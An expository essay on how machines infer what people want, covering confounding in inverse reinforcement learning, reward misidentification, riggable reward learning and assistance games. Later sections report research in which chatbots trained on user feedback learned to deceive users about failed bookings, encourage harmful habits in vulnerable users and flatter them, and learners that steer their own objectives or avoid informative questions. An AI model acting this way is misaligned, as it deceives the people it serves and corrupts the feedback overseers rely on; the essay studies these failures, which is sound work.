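The results of Kenton and colleagues' method also depend on which variables the diagram includes. If it leaves out a utility but includes that utility's causes, the method labels those causes as utilities. For example, a diagram of the café-goer that included the cafés but not the coffee would show her as wanting to be at A for its own sake.

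All these diagrams also treat the person and the machine as agents pursuing utilities. Everitt and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent whenever that predicts its behaviour well. They accept that the utility may be a kind of fiction. After training, a machine may follow a fixed policy and receive no rewards, but it still acts as if it were pursuing the old ones. They also say this stance is less useful for studying bounded rationality.

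A useful fiction may be enough to predict what a machine will do, but not to decide what to do for a person. The ordinary café-goer and the perverse one behave identically, but a machine has to distinguish between them to serve either one.

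## What do hidden causes of behaviour do to the inference?

People often react to things that a machine's records leave out. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who use blood pressure to choose between two treatments. A quarter of their patients have low blood pressure and need treatment A, and the rest need treatment B. The doctors always choose correctly, but the hospital's dataset omits blood pressure. Patients who look similar in the data therefore receive different treatments, and a machine using IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors make mistakes a quarter of the time. With the Boltzmann rule and β = 1, it would estimate B's advantage as ln 3, or about 1.1. If it then gave everyone B, a quarter of the patients would get the wrong treatment.

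Blood pressure is a confounder here, because it affects both what the doctors do and how well each treatment works.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a drone that films motorway traffic from above. It records each car's speed and position but can't capture the tail light that each driver relies on from the car in front.

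In the simplest version, the recorded traffic situation Z and the tail light L are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The driver should accelerate when Z and L match and hold back when they differ. She always does this, so she always earns a reward of 1.

In the drone's data, she accelerates half the time when Z = 0 and half the time when Z = 1. A machine that copies these frequencies earns 0.5 on average, as does every other rule based on Z alone, because Z carries no information about the light. IRL does no better, because the log-odds of accelerating are 0 in both situations. The machine therefore infers that she doesn't care whether she accelerates, although her choice matters a great deal.

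Another year of footage would only make the 50 per cent estimate more precise. A careful driver who watches the light and an indifferent one who tosses a coin produce the same recordings, so no amount of this footage can change the odds between them.

### The key and the chest

A missing variable can also lead a machine to infer rewards in the wrong places. *Data for IRL*, an online summary of a research project, uses a grid where someone must fetch a key from one corner before she can open a chest in another. Suppose the data show where she is but not whether she has the key. On squares she crosses twice, she heads first for the key's corner and later for the chest, and nothing in the data explains the change. In the project's experiment, maximum-entropy IRL accounted for her route by placing rewards along it. A machine that relied on those rewards might send her to the key's corner even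 if the chest were already open.

Maximum causal entropy IRL handles this example much better, but *Data for IRL* notes that it doesn't solve the general problem. The same summary counts social norms and temptation as hidden causes. For example, someone who stays quiet at a formal dinner may seem to have no opinion about what is being discussed, but recordings of her among friends might show that she does.

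### When a machine can still imitate the person

Some hidden causes are harmless. Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for whether a machine can match an expert's performance without seeing the reward or everything that the expert saw. They call it the π-backdoor criterion, and it works on a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action. Any path that still connects the action to the reward reflects something other than the action's own effect.
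2. Look for a set of variables that the machine can observe before acting and that blocks all of these paths. Conditioning on a common cause, or on a step in a causal chain, blocks a path. Conditioning on a common effect of two variables opens one.
3. If such a set exists, copy how often the expert takes each action given those variables. This achieves the expert's performance in every environment that fits the diagram.
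4. If there is no such set, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy learned from the data will match the expert.

In the motorway example, the tail light affects both the driver's action and her reward, and the machine can't condition on it, so the test fails. If the light affected her action but not her reward, copying her behaviour given Z would be enough.

A machine can do worse by using more of its data when some of that data records a common effect of other variables. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the drone also records when a car on the left brakes. That car reacts to the tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the driver's reward. Conditioning on the braking therefore links the driver's action to her reward through the light and the weather. A policy that ignored the braking reproduced the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly,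 with an error of 0.002, compared with 0.294 for a policy that used it.

If the test fails, the probabilities in the data may still make imitation possible. Suppose an action affects the reward only through whether the car ends up in the fast lane, which the machine can observe. The expert ends up there on 80 per cent of trips, and the machine can work out from the data that accelerating leads there 90 per cent of the time and holding back 50 per cent. If the machine accelerates on three quarters of trips, it ends up in the fast lane 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of the time and earns the same reward as the expert. It can't tell whether always accelerating would earn more, because it doesn't know whether being in the fast lane raises or lowers the reward.

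Kangrui Ruan and colleagues extended the approach to IRL in 2023. To do better than the expert, the machine needs information about the reward from a source other than the demonstrations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that partial knowledge of the reward function's form can yield a policy that consistently outperforms the expert. In the example above, a machine given the information that the fast lane was better would accelerate every time.

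### Longer tasks

These methods were hard to use on long tasks because the diagram gains a new set of nodes at every step. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) solve the problem exactly for a short stretch of time and then reuse the solution in a sliding window. This is valid if hidden causes have only short-lived effects and the causal structure is the same at every step.

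In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant walks through a maze in an unseen wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the ant's direction and the wind. During the demonstrations, the compass helps predict the expert's turns. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls. The other test uses a humanoid robot, with ground tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table shows how often each kind of method reached the goal.

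| Task | Expert | Two new methods that ignore the misleading sensor | Two older methods that ignore it | Four methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 88% | 91% and 84% | 78% and 74% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 56% | 45% and 59% | 40% and 7% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 34% | 25% and 19% | 10% and 0% | 0–5% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7% | 8% and 3% | 8% and 0% | 0–5% |

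The weaker of the two older methods, from Ruan and colleagues' work on IRL, learns by trial and error. In large mazes, it rarely got far enough to learn the later part of the route.

When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, methods that used the compass did about as well as their counterparts that ignored it, and sometimes better, so testing under those conditions would not have exposed the problem. Tagor and colleagues gave the successful methods a correct causal diagram that identified the sensor to ignore. An engineer who didn't know that wind affected the compass would have had no reason to leave it out.

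### Using the past as an instrument

Even the expert doesn't know about some of the hidden causes that affect the recorded actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use airline fares as an example. The expert who sets profit margins knows about seasonal demand, which the dataset omits. Operating costs also change the final fare, but the expert doesn't know them when setting the margin.

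Economists deal with this kind of noise by using an instrument, a variable that is related to what the expert responds to, is unrelated to the noise, and has no direct effect on the expert's action. Shao and colleagues use the record of what happened at least k steps earlier as the instrument, where k is large enough for the noise to have died away.

Suppose an expert raises an airline's fares by $0.50 for every $1 that rival airlines add to theirs. A rise in fuel costs adds $1 to rival fares and, on top of the expert's response to rivals, $1 to the airline's own. If fuel costs and older, predictable factors contribute equally to the variation in rival fares, a $1 difference in rival fares goes with a $1 difference in the airline's own fares on average. A machine that fitted this pattern would react to rivals twice as strongly as the expert does. If the machine instead predicts rival fares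 from old data and uses only the predictions, a $1 difference in predicted rival fares goes with a $0.50 difference in the airline's own on average, because the predictions contain no information about the latest fuel costs.

The machine can't observe seasonal demand, but it can partly infer it from the same history. Shao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated fare-setting task and on three simulated walking robots whose target speed only the expert knew. Each method learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. In the fare task, ordinary copying did little better than acting at random, even with access to the history. Their method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, it did about as well as a method that ignored seasonal demand, because history that old contains little information about current demand.

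The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that its duration is known. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the duration generally can't be verified from data, and that the method is unsuitable for much of healthcare, where the effects of hidden causes are rarely additive.

### How much could be missing?

An analyst who can't recover a missing variable may still want to know how much it could matter. Benac and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward function to all the recorded decisions. They then keep that function fixed and look for the smallest adjustments for each patient or episode that make the expert's actions look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much relevant information may be missing.

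They checked this measure on navigation tasks where they knew which facts were hidden. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate hidden facts each determined a turn. The measure therefore reflected how much information was missing rather than how many decisions that information affected.

They also applied it to records of how intensive-care doctors treated low blood pressure. When the data included only the time of each decision, the measure was 13.7. Adding variables that barely predicted treatment lowered it only to 13.6, while including all 14 clinical variables lowered it to 5.6. With all the variables, the ordinary reward function predicted 63 per cent of the doctors' actions, and the adjusted one matched 89 per cent.

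These figures depend on the assumption that the doctors acted almost optimally. If some were tired or mistaken, the method would count their errors as missing information. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could read the same 5.6 as a sign of poor decisions.

### Hidden causes of stated preferences

Asking people what they prefer doesn't remove the problem if they choose the questions themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies language models that learn from users' choices between two responses. It uses potential outcomes, a standard approach in medicine and economics that considers what would happen to each person under each possible treatment. Here, the treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if a person shown both responses would prefer y and 0 if she would prefer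 y′. Each person has a potential outcome for every prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only the outcomes for the few she rates.

The machine can learn the rest from other people's ratings under three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the preference a person gives for the responses she sees is her potential outcome for them.
- **No confounding:** the prompts and responses that people see are unrelated to what they would prefer.
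- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

It then follows that:

P(L(x; y, y′) = 1) = P(prefers y | saw x, y and y′)

The left side is the share of the whole population who would prefer y if everyone saw this pair. The right side is the share who preferred y among those who did see the pair. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the log-odds of this share give the difference in reward between the two responses.

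Confounding is likely when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also like more technical answers. Suppose half of all users are experts, and they write 90 per cent of the niche prompts. Experts prefer an answer full of jargon 80 per cent of the time, and novices 30 per cent. The logs for niche prompts will show:

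0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75 per cent preferring jargon

If the company instead gave niche prompts to users at random, it would find:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55 per cent preferring jargon

The inferred advantage of jargon falls from 1.1 to 0.2. Collecting more logs would only make the company more certain of the 75 per cent figure. It is correct for the people who write niche prompts now, but it will mislead the company if novices start asking niche questions too.

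The 55 per cent is an average of two groups who disagree, so it doesn't describe either group well. If the company knew who the experts were, it could give them jargon and novices plain language, which would suit 80 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of novices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest finding such differences by asking users to explain their preferences or by using background information about them.

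Positivity can't hold literally for text, since nobody will ever rate most possible responses. The data only need to cover every combination of the features people care about, but some combinations are rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. Their artificial rater gave instruction-following three times as much weight as truthfulness. They trained reward models on data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new data, including some where the correlation was negative.

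| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

In their other case study, users judge responses by either helpfulness or harmlessness. When those who cared about helpfulness wrote all the ordinary requests and those who cared about harmlessness wrote all the provocative ones, three reward models were just below 55 per cent accurate on the opposite pairings, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy improved when the training data included more of these pairings, and also when the researchers trained the model to discard information about which kind of user had written the prompt. But the researchers gave each model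 every user's objective, which a company would usually have to guess.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A reward model can predict people's preferences well and still lead to bad behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

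| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon backwards therefore predicted success about as well as moving it closer to the mouth did. The model learned to reward backward movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In these tests, the true reward didn't depend on anything hidden. The model failed because two features that nearly always changed together in the data stopped changing together once the robot started to maximise the learned reward.

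Hiding a cause made performance worse. In another feeding test, robots succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4 per cent when it didn't. Without that information, the robots brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the failures came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what good feeding was.

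Later work tries to stop irrelevant features from affecting reward models. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a language model's internal representation of a response into two parts. They predict the reward from one part and train the other to contain no information about people's preferences. To test this, they added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of the preferred responses in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In tests where the phrase was equally common in both, a standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while their model lost 1.7 points. On conversations unlike those in training, their model was 62.3 per cent accurate, compared with 59.7 per cent for the standard model.

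Yang and colleagues call the part that predicts reward "causal", but their training method seems to select only for how well it predicts. The stock phrase predicted which response people preferred in the training data, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the model has found the features that cause people's preferences.

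### What experiments can fix

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding in the jargon example, because expertise no longer affects who answers which question. An experimenter can also create the combinations that ordinary data lack. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the patient's head would have taught Tien and colleagues' model that backward movement isn't always good. Likewise, people could compare truthful responses that ignore the instructions with untruthful ones that follow them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for collecting preferences this way rather than relying on better model designs.

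No experiment can separate the effects of features that never vary independently. If every complete answer were also long, we couldn't tell from people's choices whether they valued completeness or length. This ambiguity would do no harm until a model learned to write long, incomplete answers, and someone would then have to ask people again which answers they preferred.

Other causes are beyond the machine's control. A company can choose who answers a question, but it can't turn a novice into an expert to see how her preferences change. Random assignment gives it only the average over novices and experts unless it also measures expertise. A machine also can't deliberately vary a cause that its model leaves out. If it started the person in the key-and-chest example on a different square each day, she would still visit the key's corner before the chest. Handing her the key would reveal why,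 but the machine would have a reason to do so only if its model already included the key as a possible cause.

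## Can a machine that learns by interacting influence what it learns?

A machine that can change prices, hand over keys or choose its own questions has some control over the evidence it learns from. If it is also rewarded according to the objective it is learning, it may earn more by steering the evidence towards an objective that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learning process allows this.

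### The child who asks a parent

In their example, a child must decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child, who represents the machine, asks either the mother or the father and adopts the career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1.

There are four possible environments: BB, BD, DB and DD. The first letter is the answer the mother would give and the second is the father's. The child's learning rule, ρ, never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

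| Prior over the parents' answers | The learning rule is |
|---|---|
| BB or DD, with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
| All four, with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the objective, and the learner's experience only helps it find out what those facts are. Write μ for an environment and h for a complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and h:

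P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

When the parents always agree, η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD. Asking either parent reveals which of the two environments the child is in.

A process is unriggable if the learner's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it expects to learn on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. Then, starting from any point in the interaction, this sum must be the same for every policy:

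Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h)

When all four environments are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time. The sum is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable.

The learning process is still influenceable, as shown by the environment BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from the mother, it becomes certain of R_B while BB and BD remain equally likely, so a rule η would have to make R_B certain in both environments. By the same reasoning, if the child hears "doctor" from the father, η would have to make R_D certain in both BD and DD. No rule can make both objectives certain in BD.

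In environment BD, asking the mother always gives R_B and asking the father always gives R_D. A child that knows it is in BD therefore chooses its objective by choosing whom to ask, rather than learning it.

Two causal graphs capture the difference. In both, the policy and the environment determine the history. In an influenceable process, the history then determines the objective:

policy → history → reward function

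In an uninfluenceable process, the objective comes straight from the environment, and no path leads to it from the policy:

environment → reward function

A riggable process can make the learner accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 and the child knows that the environment is BD. Asking her brings 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, whereas every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

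### Why being unriggable is not enough

Now suppose a coin toss decides which side a machine plays at chess. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the machine can swap the two rewards but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the machine makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the machine's best strategy is to make the swap and lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

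The same paper proves that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

For the child with four equally likely environments, one such process assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to BB, 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B to DD, and 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D to each of the other two. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and their reward functions average to R_B.

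The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it also covers the chess machine. One could suppose that a hidden fact settles in advance which colour should win, and that the machine's action swaps the side it plays. This process is uninfluenceable and fits all the same probabilities, but the machine still loses on purpose. An objective that the machine can't control is helpful only if the designers have correctly identified the facts that determine it.

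### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a machine to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The machine can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that would have been there if nobody had switched the machine on, the machine gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

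In general, the designers pick a default policy π and define the objective as whatever the machine would have learned by following it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The test takes place in a grid of 4 by 3 squares. The father is one step west of the child and the mother two steps east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, and each step subtracts 0.1. A child who asks nobody gives the two reward functions equal weight. The counterfactual learner's default policy is to visit the mother, so the answer she would give determines its objective. The table shows what each learner does after training and its reward according to the mother's answer.

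| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Reward | Counterfactual learner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Obeys the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Obeys the mother | 5.0 |
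| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Obeys the father | 5.2 | Obeys the father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner already knows that both parents would say "doctor". But until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, or 5. Asking would leave it with an objective worth at most 1, so it avoids the question.

The failure in the third row depends on the decision to treat the mother as the authority. If the father's word had counted instead, the ordinary learner would have done nothing wrong. The second row shows a failure either way, because the parents agree.

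The remedy requires the machine to work out what would have happened under the default policy, and the designers to specify that policy well. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to make many decisions in advance, and would lose some of their ability to correct mistakes later. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, aims to keep that ability. His agent chooses the action that would be best in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes it in the real one. People can keep improving the agent's reward function through a terminal, and this way of planning suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the improvements.

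### Does a fixed objective solve the problem?

CIRL seems to avoid the problem because the person's objective θ is fixed before play begins. Asking about θ can therefore reveal it but not change it, as an uninfluenceable process requires.

The machine also can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. In the earlier café example, a visit to A raises its probability that she prefers A from 0.5 to 0.73, and a visit to B lowers it to 0.27. The machine considers the two visits equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. The same holds for any question or experiment, as long as the machine uses one model both to predict her behaviour and to learn from it.

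This defence depends on how accurately the machine models the person. Suppose the machine assumes that she answers truthfully 95 per cent of the time, however it words the question. In fact, whether it asks "Shall I order from A?" or "Shall I order from B?", she says yes 90 per cent of the time out of politeness, whatever she prefers. Asking about A leaves the machine with an average probability of 0.86 that she prefers A, and asking about B leaves it with 0.14. The wording largely determines what the machine believes about her θ, even though θ itself hasn't changed.

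A machine that planned with this wrong model would have no reason to favour either wording, because it would predict an average of 0.5 from both. The danger is greater if engineers train the machine by trial and error to score well on its own estimate of her reward. If A's orders are easier to fill, training will favour the question about A, even if nothing in the machine represents her politeness. Armstrong and colleagues similarly note that if learning, for the child, means asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent".

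### When the preferences themselves change

The defence also fails if interaction changes what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that θ can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on the machine's action. The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

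In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would object beforehand but approve afterwards, so it is unclear whether the system should serve his earlier or later preferences.

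Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers:

| Which preferences count | What this gives up |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system may gain by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end, applied to the whole period | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she has at the start | She can't change her mind, and her later self may be miserable |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her |
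| Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Those she has now, ignoring all later steps | The system plans badly, and quick forms of influence still pay |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and pursuing those preferences may still change hers |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

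An assistant can change a person's wishes even by serving the original ones. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him enough, he becomes one and then hates it. An assistant that stayed loyal to his original ambition would keep him working as a poet, and his later self would lose 10 per step.

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that looks only one step ahead is safe for Bob, but it will serve clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

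A defender of CIRL could let θ describe how the person's preferences ought to develop, and keep θ fixed. This is the seventh answer in the table, but someone would still have to decide how those preferences ought to develop, and behaviour alone seems unable to settle that. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Bob's numbers could equally describe a pupil who hates the violin until a teacher gets him started.

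Their examples are very small, and they assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes. Relaxing that assumption would make the problem harder. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

### Systems trained on user feedback

Companies now train language models partly on users' reactions, which gives the models a chance to influence the feedback they learn from. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they said about themselves and encourage their harmful habits, while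 giving everyone else suitable advice.

In another setting, a booking tool kept failing and users couldn't see the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. The researchers had built exploitable users into the simulation, so the results show what training does when such users exist, not how common they are.

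El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They compared each trained model with its original on five kinds of harmful content, which became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model and fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other. Real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 choices. But misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, so the increase can't explain much of the preference.

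The clearest evidence from real users comes from a randomised test at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
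|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The end of a conversation leads to both the goodbye and the heart, so this is the same kind of confounding that misled the reward models in the previous section. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and Han and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so the goodbyes may account for little of the 28 per cent.

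In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signal probably amplified the problem, although several other changes were made at the same time. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it, then began withdrawing it within days.

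A system can also learn to score well on a model of its users' preferences without pleasing the users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots. On user conversations, version 12 scored higher on the reward model in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent in a week-long test with users. The team now treats very high scores as a warning. It also did not train directly on predicted user reactions, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

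Users' ratings may not reflect harm until they have acted on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that a language model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but it was still above average where there were signs that their beliefs about reality had been. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the model for misleading people who hadn't found out.

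## Do assistants that interact do better in practice?

A machine that interacts can learn things it could not learn by watching, and it can start helping before it has finished learning. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) examines the second advantage by comparing two designs. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single policy does both, as in CIRL. Rohin Shah, who led the work, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot in Alice's kitchen.

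### One plan for learning and acting

Alice wants a pie, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it now, ask which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice gets home at six. The robot starts the crust at five and serves the pie at seven. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts could wait until six to ask and serve the pie at eight, or it could guess the filling and be wrong two times in three if all three fillings are equally likely.

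The two-module robot can't make the better plan because its acting module can't ask questions. Shah and colleagues also considered alternating the modules, with ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting. This doesn't help, because the acting module still plans as if it will never learn anything more, so it might add its best guess at the filling minutes before Alice arrives.

A single policy can also avoid pointless questions. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would hide if Martians landed. The robot would learn something about her reward function from each answer. A robot that plans its questions and actions together can predict that Martians are unlikely to affect what it does, and ask about them only if that changes.

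The robot can also learn from Alice and help her within the same task. While loading the dishwasher, it may see her collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner would watch her make one pie before helping with the next.

Reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot acts. An optimal assistant therefore can't do worse on average than an optimal reward learner with the same model of Alice. But the 2020 paper is about optimal agents, and computing an optimal policy is intractable for all but small problems, so this result doesn't show whether an assistant that engineers can build does better.

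### Learning to ask by practising

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together, one playing the person and the other the assistant. The two players move around a 5-by-5 grid for ten steps, collecting objects of two kinds. One kind is worth 1 to both players and the other is worth −1, but only the network playing the person is given the information about which is which. In one version, each of the person's moves also carries a penalty of 0.4. The table shows the average joint score.

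| | Her moves are free | Her moves cost 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With an assistant that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the full assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With an assistant told which objects to collect | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a penalty, the simulated person learned to do very little, and the assistant could infer the right objects even from her staying still.

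In another experiment, the assistant learned to do something like asking a question. Each player could see only the neighbouring squares, and half the time the assistant already knew whether to collect the object, so the simulated person had no reason to volunteer this information. When the assistant didn't know, it moved to where she could see it. She then moved until she could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

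Ten people then replaced the simulated person in a version where the players collected either lemons or plums. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with help and 3.8 alone, a significant difference, but the assistants had averaged 4.6 with their training partners. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, the average with help was 4.7, so people must have scored far lower when the assistant collected the wrong fruit than when they played alone.

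Woodward and colleagues blame habits that the two networks developed together. In one experiment, a pair always started by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. These habits are arbitrary codes, like the reversed signals in the office-supplies game. Shah suggests that training doesn't remove them because two programs that share a reward can reach the highest score with each other and still do very badly with anyone else. In a competitive game, an opponent will exploit any weakness, which forces a program to fix it.

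### Ten to the power of 400 possible houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested assistance games on a much larger problem. A person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

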